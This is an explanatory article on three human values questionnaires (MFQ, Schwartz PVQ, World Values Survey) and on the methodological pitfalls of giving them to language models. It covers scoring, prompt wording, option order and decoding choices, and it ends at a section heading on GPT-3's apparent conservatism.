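# Moral Foundations, Schwartz value and World Values Survey questionnaires given to language models

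## The three surveys and what their scores mean in people

Psychologists and sociologists measure people's values with questionnaires. A respondent rates a few dozen short statements, and a scoring rule turns the ratings into a handful of numbers, each representing how much weight the person gives to something such as loyalty, achievement or religion. Researchers have recently given the same questionnaires to large language models and published the scores as the models' moral or cultural profiles. Much of this work uses one of three questionnaires: the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which comes from American moral psychology; the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), by the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz; and the World Values Survey (WVS), which social scientists have repeated in waves since 1981 on national samples in about 100 countries.

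The models' profiles often look politically liberal and culturally Western. Both labels are based on comparisons with human respondents. An MFQ profile, for example, counts as liberal if it resembles that of American liberals who filled in the same questionnaire. How well the questionnaires work on people therefore matters a good deal.

### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

In moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, moral judgments come from several separate sets of intuitions. The original version has five. Care concerns the suffering of others, and fairness concerns justice, rights and reciprocity. Loyalty concerns duties to a family, team or country, authority concerns obedience and respect for tradition, and purity (also called sanctity) concerns disgust, chastity and the sacred. Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations,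 because they protect individuals, and the other three the binding foundations, because they hold groups together.

The standard form is Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), or MFQ-30. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant 15 considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One care item is "whether or not someone suffered emotionally". In the second half, they rate their agreement with 15 statements, again from 0 to 5. One authority item is "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." Two extra items, including one on whether somebody's skill at math bears on right and wrong, are there to detect people who are not paying attention. Each foundation's score is the sum of its six items and ranges from 0 to 30.

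Not all published scores use that range. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, a protocol for a study of charitable giving, divides each sum by six to give a score from 0 to 5. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* codes the same answers from 1 to 6, then averages care and fairness into one individualizing score and the other three foundations into one binding score. A care score of 4 therefore represents different answers in the two papers.

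The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity, according to the scoring notes on the form. Moderates therefore score about five points higher on the individualizing foundations (care and fairness) than on the binding ones (loyalty, authority and purity). Scoring highest on care and fairness and lowest on purity is ordinary for Americans, and liberals differ in having a larger gap between the two groups.

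The evidence for that political pattern comes from *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009), which tested it in four ways. In the first, 1,613 volunteers rated the relevance of moral concerns. Liberals rated care and fairness higher than conservatives did, and conservatives rated loyalty, authority and purity higher. A second sample of 2,212 also judged concrete statements, and on these the two groups differed most on the binding foundations. With age, gender, income and education held constant, the standardized effect of being more conservative was −0.32 on care, −0.43 on fairness, +0.67 on loyalty, +0.62 on authority and +0.57 on purity. Strong conservatives gave all five about equal weight.

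The results of the other two tests were less clear-cut. In one, more than 8,000 people said how much money they would want for breaking a taboo, such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. Conservatives demanded much more than liberals to violate the binding foundations, as predicted. But once the analysis controlled for religious attendance and other background differences, they also demanded very slightly more on care and fairness, which the theory had not predicted. Graham and colleagues suspect that conservatives resist putting a price on any moral rule. Libertarians set the lowest prices on all five foundations, and their profile looked more like that of liberals than of conservatives, so a low binding score alone does not show that someone is on the left.

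For the last test, the team counted moral words in 69 Unitarian and 34 Southern Baptist sermons. Loyalty words appeared more than twice as often in the liberal Unitarian sermons, the reverse of the prediction. When raters read the passages, however, they found that Unitarian preachers often used those words to reject group loyalty.

All the questionnaire respondents in these studies were volunteers on research websites, though Graham and colleagues mention an early replication in a nationally representative American sample. They call the relevance ratings "self-theories about moral judgment", meaning what people believe guides their judgments, which may differ from what actually does.

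The Moral Foundations Vignettes, a separate set of materials, measure moral judgment more directly than the questionnaire does. They are 132 one-sentence scenes, most of them written to violate one foundation and no other. Every scene opens with "You see", and respondents rate the behavior from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". In one care scene, a girl tells a boy that his older brother is much better looking. Some scenes cover liberty (coercion by someone with power), which neither version of the questionnaire scores. Others show acts that are merely odd, such as drinking coffee with a spoon, as a control.

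Political differences shrink when people judge scenes like these. In experiments in Britain and the United States, respondents from opposite ends of the political spectrum ranked the violations in much the same order of severity, but they agreed far less when ranking MFQ items. So part of the liberal–conservative contrast depends on asking about abstract principles, or on which principles the MFQ includes.

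### The second version, and comparison across countries

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the questionnaire with data from 25 populations. (WEIRD is psychologists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) The new version, MFQ-2, measures six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit or contribution) replace the single foundation of fairness. Some papers on language models list the six foundations incorrectly.

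The new form drops the relevance ratings, which had lowered the consistency of the scales and confused some researchers. Respondents rate how well each of 36 statements describes them or their opinions, from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income" is an equality item, and "I think people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute" is a proportionality item. A foundation's score is the average of its six items.

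When fairness is split into equality and proportionality, the two scores predict opposite political leanings. In a model that predicted left–right position from all six scores across 19 countries, higher equality scores predicted a more left-wing position (a coefficient of −0.57) and higher proportionality scores a more right-wing one (+0.30). Higher care scores also predicted a more left-wing position, while higher loyalty, authority and purity scores predicted a more right-wing one. Equality and proportionality were only weakly correlated, at 0.21 on average and about zero in Belgium. You can't tell from a high fairness score on the MFQ-30 which of the two a respondent has in mind.

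The grouping into individualizing and binding foundations also generalizes poorly across countries. Atari and colleagues found the expected two clusters in American data, but in 16 of their 19 other countries the six foundations formed a single cluster. The exceptions were Ireland, New Zealand and Peru, and the Peruvian clusters did not match the theory because equality clustered with purity.

Comparing scores between countries requires measurement invariance, which comes in degrees. Configural invariance means that the same items group together everywhere. Metric invariance adds that each item is equally strongly related to its foundation everywhere. Scalar invariance adds that people who care equally about a foundation give the same answer on average, whatever their country or language. If a translated sentence about chastity sounds milder in Spanish than in Arabic, scalar invariance fails,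 and a gap between two national averages may come from the translation rather than from a difference in how much people care about chastity.

The older MFQ has a poor record here. Even in its home country, its scales are only loosely consistent. The reliabilities cited in the charitable-giving protocol range from 0.65 for fairness to 0.84 for purity. These are values of Cronbach's alpha, which rises toward 1 as the items in a scale agree with one another, and the usual minimum is 0.70. Hundreds of studies had already used the questionnaire when *Remapping the foundations of morality* tested the existing models of how its items group together and found that they all fit poorly. The paper offers a new model that fits and held up in several large samples.

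Findings from other countries conflict. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, recovered the five foundations across 30 societies with a short form of the questionnaire, although how strongly the items were tied to their foundations differed between Western and non-Western societies. Other researchers gave a 20-item form to students in 27 countries and could not fit the five-foundation model properly. In each of the first nine countries they tried, the model produced at least one correlation above 1 between two foundations, which is impossible and usually means that the model has more factors than the answers can support. Atari and colleagues object that the 30-society result depends on sorting all the societies into just two groups. Neither result justifies comparing national averages.

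MFQ-2 does better, with five of its six foundations within the tolerable limit. Atari and colleagues estimated what share of the item parameters that matter for comparing averages differed between countries, and set the limit at 25%. The share was 5.3% for care, 11.4% for proportionality, 16.7% for authority, 21.9% for equality and 24.6% for loyalty, but 39.5% for purity. The item that varied most describes the human body as a temple. Purity scores also rise most steeply with a country's cultural distance from the United States, so the largest cultural difference in the data is on the foundation that is least comparable between countries.

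Japanese respondents had the lowest average of all 19 countries on five of the six foundations, including care. This is probably because many of them avoid the top of a rating scale, rather than because they have weaker moral concerns of nearly every sort. Unlike Schwartz's scoring, MFQ scoring doesn't correct for such habits.

### Schwartz's circle and the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz's 1992 theory covers values in general, meaning the broad goals that guide a person's life, whether or not they concern morality. It distinguishes ten values and arranges them in a circle. In order, they are universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people close to oneself), conformity and tradition (which share a segment), security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, which sits next to universalism.

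The theory's main prediction is that neighboring values on the circle are compatible and opposite values conflict. Neighbors serve similar motives, so a person who rates one highly tends to rate the other highly too. Opposites conflict because acting on one gets in the way of the other. For example, power sits opposite universalism and benevolence, and someone who spends a career pursuing power will often have to neglect other people's welfare. Schwartz groups the ten values under four headings, with openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) opposite self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism falls between openness to change and self-enhancement, and authors place it in either group.

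Researchers test the circle by computing the correlations between all the values and plotting the values in two dimensions so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. If the theory is right, the points form a ring in the predicted order.

The PVQ measures these values indirectly, by giving respondents short portraits of people and asking how much each person is like them. The portraits match the respondent's gender, and the answers run from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). One portrait for power describes a man for whom being rich is important, and one for self-direction describes a man who likes to think up new ideas and do things in his own way. A value's score is the average rating of its portraits. The PVQ-40 has 40 portraits, three to six for each of the ten values. The revised version, PVQ-RR, has 57, three for each of 19 narrower values. For example, it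 splits universalism into concern, nature and tolerance, and it adds humility and face (one's public image). *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* collects the authorized translations of both versions, along with an older survey and a 21-item version that the European Social Survey uses.

Some people rate nearly every portrait as similar to themselves, while others rarely go above the middle of the scale. Schwartz is interested in priorities, meaning how much one value matters to a person compared with that person's other values. Researchers therefore usually centre the scores by subtracting the respondent's average rating over all items, $m$, from the raw average for each value $v$, $x_v$, which gives a centred score of $x_v - m$.

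Suppose that a much shortened questionnaire has one item for each of four values, and that two people answer it.

| | Respondent A, raw | Respondent A, centred | Respondent B, raw | Respondent B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | +1.0 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Self-direction | 6 | +1.0 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Security | 5 | 0.0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Power | 3 | −2.0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Overall mean | 5.0 | | 2.5 | |

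A's raw score for power is higher than B's, 3 against 2, but centring reverses the order, to −2.0 against −0.5. Power is far down A's list of values, and A's 3 looked high only because A rates everything high. Centring also reverses the order of some national averages from the MFQ-2. Japan's raw purity score (2.63) is below Mexico's (2.81), but after subtracting each country's own average over the six foundations, Japan's score is higher, at about −0.1 against about −0.7.

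Schwartz's scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies centred scores for comparing the averages of two groups and raw ratings for factor analysis. Centring removes a person's overall level of rating, which some specialists argue can be meaningful. And because each respondent's centred scores must balance out at zero, a person who is high on one value has to be low somewhere else. For $k$ values with equal variances and equally many items, this forces the average correlation between them to $-1/(k-1)$, or about −0.06 for the 19 values of the PVQ-RR. This effect is too small to create Schwartz's oppositions between values, but it contributes to them, and centred data give a rounder circle of values than raw data do.

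Of the three surveys, this one has the strongest human evidence. In 2022, Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch examined the PVQ-RR in 49 cultural groups and 32 languages, with more than 53,000 respondents. The 19 values appeared around the circle in the predicted order, and almost all of them reached metric invariance. Metric invariance supports comparing how values relate to one another and to other variables, but strictly speaking, comparing averages between countries requires scalar invariance.

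People also rank the values in a similar order nearly everywhere. Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001 that benevolence, self-direction and universalism rank highest in most nations, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. A new respondent who puts benevolence first and power last therefore matches the human norm, as does one with a high care score on the MFQ.

The wording is still being revised after decades of use. *Revision and cross cultural adaptation of the Human Values Scale* (2025), co-written by Schwartz, cuts the European Social Survey's version from 21 items to 20 and makes the items shorter and simpler.

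### The World Values Survey and the cultural map

Unlike the other two, the WVS is a long interview on religion, politics, work, family and many other topics. It has no overall score. Some questions use ten-point scales, and others offer two, three or four labelled answers. The survey is best known for the cultural map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from a small selection of its questions. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page, they claim that two scales can explain cultural differences in the world.

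The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the horizontal one from survival to self-expression values. Five indicators mainly determine each.

| Axis | Indicator | Answer format | Answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | Importance of God in one's life | 1 to 10 | Not important |
| Secular-rational | Qualities that children should learn | Index from a list of qualities | Independence and determination, not obedience and religious faith |
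| Secular-rational | Whether abortion is justifiable | 1 to 10 | Always justifiable |
| Secular-rational | Pride in one's nationality | Four steps | Not proud |
| Secular-rational | More respect for authority in future | Good, don't mind, bad | Bad |
| Self-expression | Most important goals for the country | Index from two choices among four goals | More say for citizens and free speech, not order and stable prices |
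| Self-expression | Happiness | Four steps | Very happy |
| Self-expression | Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 1 to 10 | Always justifiable |
| Self-expression | Signing a petition | Have done, might do, would never do | Have done |
| Self-expression | Trust in other people | Two options | Most people can be trusted |

Principal component analysis, a method for summarizing many correlated measurements with a few, turns the ten answers into two coordinates. The analyst first subtracts each indicator's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that a ten-point question counts no more than a two-way choice. This gives standardized scores $z_1$ to $z_{10}$. The analyst then finds the weights $w_1$ to $w_{10}$, with squares that add up to 1, that make the sum $w_1z_1 + \dots + w_{10}z_{10}$ vary as much as possible across cases. That sum is the first component. The second is the weighted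 sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. The analyst then rotates the two axes, which loses no information, until each depends mostly on its own five indicators. A respondent's coordinates are the two weighted sums, and a country's position is the average of its respondents' coordinates.

Across countries, the two dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation in the ten indicators, so countries where people place great importance on God are very likely also to have high levels of national pride, deference to authority and opposition to abortion. The same answers are much more weakly correlated among individuals, and many people are devout and also sign petitions.

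The map's zero point is the average of everyone in the data, so a position is relative to the countries and waves that the analyst included. With only ten indicators, a single answer also has a large effect on a person's position. If a quarter of all respondents say that most people can be trusted, the standard deviation of that item is 0.43, and one person who switches answers moves by 2.3 standard deviations on it. Such jumps average out in a national sample of a thousand or more, but a single respondent's position is very coarse. The calculation produces only positions. Inglehart and Welzel drew the borders of the labelled regions on the published map, such as "Protestant Europe" and "Confucian", guided by religious and colonial history.

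The names of the axes are an interpretation too. Inglehart theorized that people who grow up with economic security stop worrying about survival and start caring about autonomy and expression, and that this is why happiness, trust and tolerance of homosexuality share an axis. Rich countries score toward the self-expression end, and countries with high self-expression scores tend to be stable democracies, which supports his interpretation.

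Researchers disagree about whether the answers mean the same thing everywhere. The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the WVS value scales for invariance in 2016 and concluded that they are comparable only among a small group of rich democracies. Welzel and colleagues replied in 2021 that critics overstate the problem, because a national average can predict a country's institutions well even where the items correlate differently from one population to the next. Their reply is a reasonable defense of using the map to describe countries, but it gives much less support for using it to infer a single respondent's values, since it relies on the predictive success of population averages.

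## How a survey is put to a model, and how wording changes the answers

Giving a values questionnaire to a language model involves more decisions than giving it to a person. Researchers choose how to phrase the instruction, whether to show one item at a time or the whole survey, what to do when the model declines to answer, how many times to ask, and how to turn the output into a score. Some of these decisions can shift a model's scores by more than the typical gap between two countries' human averages.

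### Putting the items to the model

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) used a typical prompt to give 21 models 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. The prompt contains an instruction to rate how wrong a behavior is, a description of the scene, five options coded from 0 ("Not at all wrong") to 4 ("Extremely wrong"), and an instruction to respond only with a code. The model may add a comment on the line after the code. Kirgis sent each scene in a separate call, so the model could not see its earlier answers and the order of the scenes could not affect the results.

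Libovický (2026) instead put 143 WVS questions to each model in a single conversation in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. The model therefore reads its earlier answers before each new question, much as in a human interview. Researchers can then check whether answers within a session are consistent with one another, but an odd early answer can also affect later ones.

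Surveys written for people include questions about things a model doesn't have. Libovický left out questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably reject, and made others less personal, for example by replacing "your life" with "human life". This reduces refusals but changes the question, since an atheist can say without contradiction that religion matters a great deal in human life.

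Researchers handle the remaining refusals in very different ways. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, discarded them. They used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one group or another. When they repeated an earlier study by Takemoto with Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, the model picked neither option in about 20% of its replies, typically writing that it could not choose because both involved deaths. Oh and Demberg consider that a good response in principle, but it contributes nothing to the scores. Discarding refusals is harmless only if they occur at random. If a model refuses mostly on the hardest dilemmas, its scores mainly reflect its answers to the easier ones.

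In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) gave models the PVQ one item at a time. They made refusals impossible by taking the most probable letter from A to F, even if a refusal was more probable. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) discarded refusals and asked again until they had a usable answer. Researchers can also press the model to answer, but this risks changing its choices. When Oh and Demberg added an instruction never to start a response with "I", Llama 2 changed its choice in 87% of the dilemmas, though the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in only 12%.

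Studies also differ in how many times they ask each question. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token, so the answer is the same every time (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). Under sampling, it picks at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Libovický lists 25 earlier studies that gave surveys to models. Ten used one answer per question, either a single random draw or the greedy answer, and only four drew 100 answers per question.

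The choice between sampling and greedy decoding can alone reverse a conclusion. Libovický rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences between a model's answers and a country's human averages. Between human populations, this measure ranges from 0.009 (United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). Mistral 7B, a small French model that had to give its reasons before each answer, scored 0.022 against the United States with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. The sampled score puts the model about as close to Americans as one Western country is to another, while the greedy score puts it much further from them than Germany is from Iran. Part of the gap is probably arithmetic, since greedy decoding gives a single whole-number answer, which usually lies further from a population average than the mean of many sampled answers does. Libovický recommends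 drawing dozens of samples.

### Four ways to get a number

Suppose that a model rates one of the vignettes, and that its probabilities for the five codes are as follows.

| Code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A researcher can ask the same question many times and keep the most common answer, which here is 2. This majority vote discards everything else in the table, so the score would still be 2 if every 3 became a 4.

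Averaging the samples uses all the answers. The average approaches 1.95 as the number of samples grows. Its standard error is 0.35 with ten samples, which is sizable on a five-point scale, and 0.11 with 100.

If the company that runs the model reveals the probabilities, no sampling is necessary. The expected score is the sum of each code multiplied by its probability:

$$E = \sum_k s_k p_k = 0(0.10) + 1(0.25) + 2(0.35) + 3(0.20) + 4(0.10) = 1.95$$

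The calculation goes wrong if it includes only the most probable codes. With the top three (2, 1 and 3), the sum is $0.70 + 0.25 + 0.60 = 1.55$, which is 0.40 too low. The three probabilities add up to only 0.80, so the formula in effect scores the missing 0.20 as "not at all wrong". Dividing by 0.80 gives 1.94, which is nearly right. Rescaling can still mislead when the missing codes are all at one end of the scale, so it is better to collect all five probabilities.

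Kirgis's published formula adds up only the three most probable answer codes and does not rescale. The error is negligible when a model puts nearly all its probability on one or two codes. Otherwise, it makes the model look more lenient than it is. Kirgis could apply the formula only to xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, and averaged ten answers for the others, so the study's comparisons between companies are partly comparisons between scoring methods.

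*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) describes other weaknesses of token probabilities. A model may begin its reply with "My answer is", so the first token doesn't reveal its choice, and OpenAI's service returns only the 20 most probable tokens, which may not include every option. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting a closed answer, using ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated responses to political surveys. They listed the options in full or by letter, in the original or reversed order, and measured how well a model's answers agreed across the four versions (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model had to write out one permitted option, and 0.76 when it answered freely and then classified its own reply. The models were predicting the answers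 of voters described to them, but first-token probabilities probably have the same weakness when models give their default answers.

The last method is to ask the model for a whole distribution, such as 10% for one option and 25% for the next. Daryani and colleagues did this ten times per question and averaged the results. Ahnert and colleagues found that stated distributions matched the spread of human answers best. However, these distributions are the model's forecasts of how people would answer, rather than its own answers. Even when Daryani and colleagues named no country, they asked about "a population of adults". A model could forecast that most adults consider God very important and still choose "not important" when asked directly.

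Daryani and colleagues preferred this method to repeated sampling because variation between a model's answers does not necessarily represent variation in a population. The software draws the answers at random from one set of probabilities, so the differences between them do not come from different lives and convictions, as differences between people's answers do. The researcher sets the temperature, which controls how widely the answers vary. A temperature of $T$ makes each probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$. If the probabilities in the table are for a temperature of 1, the standard deviation of the answers is 1.12. It falls to 0.86 at a temperature of 0.5 and to zero at a temperature of 0, with no change to the model. More samples give a more precise estimate of how one model answers one prompt, but 1,000 samples are not equivalent to 1,000 respondents.

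The sampled answers also don't correlate with one another the way people's answers do. Libovický treated each session as a respondent and calculated the correlations between all the questions. The correlation patterns of any two national populations differed by between 0.64 and 0.95. Mistral's pattern differed from the American one by 1.62, even in the setup that brought its average answers closest to the American averages. Its answers were also more strongly correlated with one another than people's are.

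### Option order and labels

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether changing a survey's layout changes its results. They gave 180 four-option opinion questions from the WVS and Pew Research Center surveys to five leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In one version, 1 stood for "Very important" and 4 for "Not at all important", and the other version reversed the order. They also varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its full text. They set the temperature to 0 and averaged three runs, so random sampling can explain little of the difference between versions.

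The standard deviation between 15 countries' human answers, used as a yardstick, was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the layout shifted every model's answers significantly, often by more than 0.114. If anything, the paper's measure understates the shift. As printed, it weights each version's average by that version's share of the answers, which gives half the actual difference when the two versions are equally common.

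*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a similar effect in a different set-up, where models answered as members of described social groups. Flipping the response scale moved their average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.8 points on a ten-point WVS question. The models favored whichever options came later in the list. Human respondents sometimes do this too, but the effect in humans is generally modest.

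When Khan and colleagues reversed the list, each option changed both its place and its number, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. *GYROval* (2026) reviews attempts to do so and concludes that labels such as "A" influence models' choices more than positions do, though researchers still disagree about the direction of the bias. The bias is clearly large. In an experiment by Brucks and Toubia that the review describes, GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time, and the bias disappeared only when they combined the results of all 32 versions of the prompt.

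Oh and Demberg varied labels and order separately. They asked which of two cases was better for a self-driving car, then swapped the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2", swapped the contents, or used "(A)" and "(B)" instead. With "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 almost always either chose (B) or gave an invalid answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed. Mistral 7B changed its choice in 10% of dilemmas when the labels swapped places, but in 78% when the contents did. A preference for a position fits these results better than Oh and Demberg's interpretation, a preference for a label, because a model that followed the label would have changed its choice in both tests.

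The same team found a flaw in Takemoto's study that can make such habits look like values. In the dilemmas Takemoto's program generated, choosing Case 1 saved the larger group about three times as often as it saved the smaller one. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore appear to favor saving more lives. After Oh and Demberg balanced the cases, two versions of the open model OLMo, which chose "Case 2" at least 95% of the time, showed almost no preference on many of the dimensions.

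Oh and Demberg then tried 16 forms of the prompt, with changes as small as ending the instruction with a question mark. The proportion of dilemmas in which a model made the same choice in all 16 was zero for Llama 2, 0.01% for Mistral, 1.28% for Llama 3 8B and 12.61% for Llama 3.1 70B. The test is severe because a single changed answer counts as failure, and random guessing would pass it in about 0.003% of cases. On average, a new form changed the 70B model's choice in 16% of dilemmas when the options were labelled "Case" and 25% when they were labelled with letters. The model was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. The models did well across the same prompts when one case killed people and the other spared them, so failure to follow the instructions doesn't fully explain the inconsistency.

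### Neutral options and reasons

The answer options can determine whether a model seems to have a preference at all. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, using prompts that forced it to choose between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked the same model which of two people from different countries it would prefer to save, for every pairing of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, its answers favored some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle in every comparison.

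Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the forced choice. Their conclusion is a fair criticism of calling the ranking a deeply held bias. But "No preference" is also the safe answer when asked whose life matters more, and a model trained to give safe answers may choose it regardless of what it would do under pressure. Forced choices can reveal a slight leaning that a neutral option hides, but they can't show how strong the leaning is.

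The number of points on the scale mattered less in another experiment by Khan and colleagues, who had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and then asked the five models to judge 600 pairs. Using four, five or six points made a difference of at most 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking for two or three sentences of reasoning made a difference of up to 0.77, although the effect was close to zero for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy. The printed prompt asks for the reasoning first but puts the line for the rating above it, so the models may have written the rating first and then justified it.

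Libovický found that asking models to give reasons before answering had no consistent effect on their WVS answers. When answers were sampled, giving reasons first moved Llama 3 and Mistral closer to American averages and EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, further away. Letting models answer freely adds another source of variation. Oh and Demberg cite work by Röttger and colleagues (2024) in which models answered differently when asked directly whether they supported a policy than when given a hypothetical scenario about the same issue.

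### Unrelated text before the question

Kovač and colleagues mostly kept the question the same and changed its context. They gave the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, in three sets of conditions. In the first, each item followed a short simulated conversation about chess, grammar, history, a joke or a poem. In the second, the item appeared as a chat message, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX. In the third, it followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a genre of music. They repeated the questionnaire in every condition with 50 random orders of the answer options.

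The conversations and text formats significantly changed the scores for all ten values, and the music paragraphs did so for all but power. The largest difference was 5.86 standard deviations, for power between the chat and C++ formats. In the human studies that Kovač and colleagues used for comparison, the largest change was 0.53 standard deviations, over eight years of early adulthood or after reading a text meant to encourage benevolence.

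These two numbers are not really comparable. The human number is the change divided by how much people differ from one another. The model's number is the change divided by how much its scores vary when the same options are shuffled, which may be so little that even a small change produces an enormous effect.

A second comparison avoids this problem. Kovač and colleagues correlated the ordering of the ten values in one condition with the ordering in another. For young adults measured eight years apart, the average correlation was 0.59. For the model, it was 0.05 between the chat and C++ formats, so the two orderings were almost unrelated. Between conversation topics, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Centring the scores would not change these correlations, because it subtracts the same number from all ten.

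The music paragraphs had much less effect than changes in text format. Even the profiles from the two least similar music conditions, gospel and heavy metal, had a correlation of 0.77, about what one study found for Swedish soldiers before and after six months in Afghanistan. Unrelated prose changed the details of the profile but left most of its order intact, while presenting the questionnaire as computer code could produce a different profile altogether. Across six models of the time, the average correlation between text formats ranged from 0.13 to 0.49.

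### Why some studies find stable answers

Other researchers report that rewording the questions hardly changes models' answers. Daryani and colleagues write that Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models WVS questions with their usual prompts and with altered ones, and that the two sets of answers correlated above 0.96. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Moore and colleagues that found models somewhat more consistent on value-laden questions than other work suggests, though still inconsistent on controversial topics.

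Much of the disagreement comes from what each team changed. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) made seven kinds of change to the same questions. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three sets of value questions, including the WVS, and three sets of factual ones, all at temperature 0. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt versions that produced the model's most common answer, so a score of 1 means the answer never changed.

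| Change to the prompt | Value questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.328 | 0.485 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.743 | 0.873 |
| Labels of the options | 0.771 | 0.827 |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | 0.888 | 0.938 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.928 | 0.943 |
| Synonyms | 0.933 | 0.938 |

These models' answers would look fairly stable in a study that only paraphrased the instruction, but close to arbitrary in one that only shuffled the answer options. The paraphrases also left the survey items unchanged, so they don't show whether rewording a statement about religion or authority would change the answers.

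The lowest figures need some caution. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched substitute labels to the original options, but for shuffled options they mention tracking only the correct answer, and value questions have no correct answer. If they compared letters instead of the options behind them, a model that chose the same option each time would look inconsistent. The low score on factual questions is also suspicious, since a model that can answer a question correctly should do so wherever the right option appears. The experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Oh and Demberg support the general finding that presentation matters a great deal, but 0.328 may exaggerate its effect.

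Studies also differ in what they measure. Oh and Demberg counted changes in single answers, which an average can hide because a shift toward "agree" on one question may cancel a shift toward "disagree" on another. *Stance Drift* (2026) reports a visible effect of answer order, yet its overall measure rose only from 0.570 to 0.584 when the options were reversed. The correlations that Liu and colleagues report come from distributions that the models stated, where a slight shift moves a few percentage points, but the same shift can flip the answer when a model has to pick one option.

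Larger models also tend to answer more consistently. When models had to write out one option, Ahnert and colleagues found that agreement between option formats rose from 0.18 in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters to 0.74 in those with 32 to 70 billion. The most alarming results on moral dilemmas come from small models, and Kovač and colleagues tested models from 2023. Today's leading models are probably steadier, but the five that Khan and colleagues tested were among the best available, and their answers still changed with the layout.

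The usual remedy is to show the options in several orders and average the results, as Kovač and colleagues did. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reversed the scale for half of its samples. *GYROval* concludes that no other remedy works for models that researchers can reach only through a company's service. Averaging removes the bias from the score, but it can hide the fact that a model isn't responding to the questions. Suppose a model always picks the last of the PVQ's six options. If the order is reversed half the time, half its answers are 6s and half are 1s, so every value averages 3.5. The model would look like a moderate respondent with no strong priorities. Researchers can therefore interpret the average only alongside a count of how often the model chose the same option in both orders.

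## Moral Foundations scores and the apparent political lean

In an early study, *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the MFQ-30 to Google's PaLM and four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Most of the models' default answers were closest to those of conservative people. Studies of later models have mostly reported a lean to the left, but the questions and human comparison groups changed along with the models.

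### Why GPT-3 looked conservative

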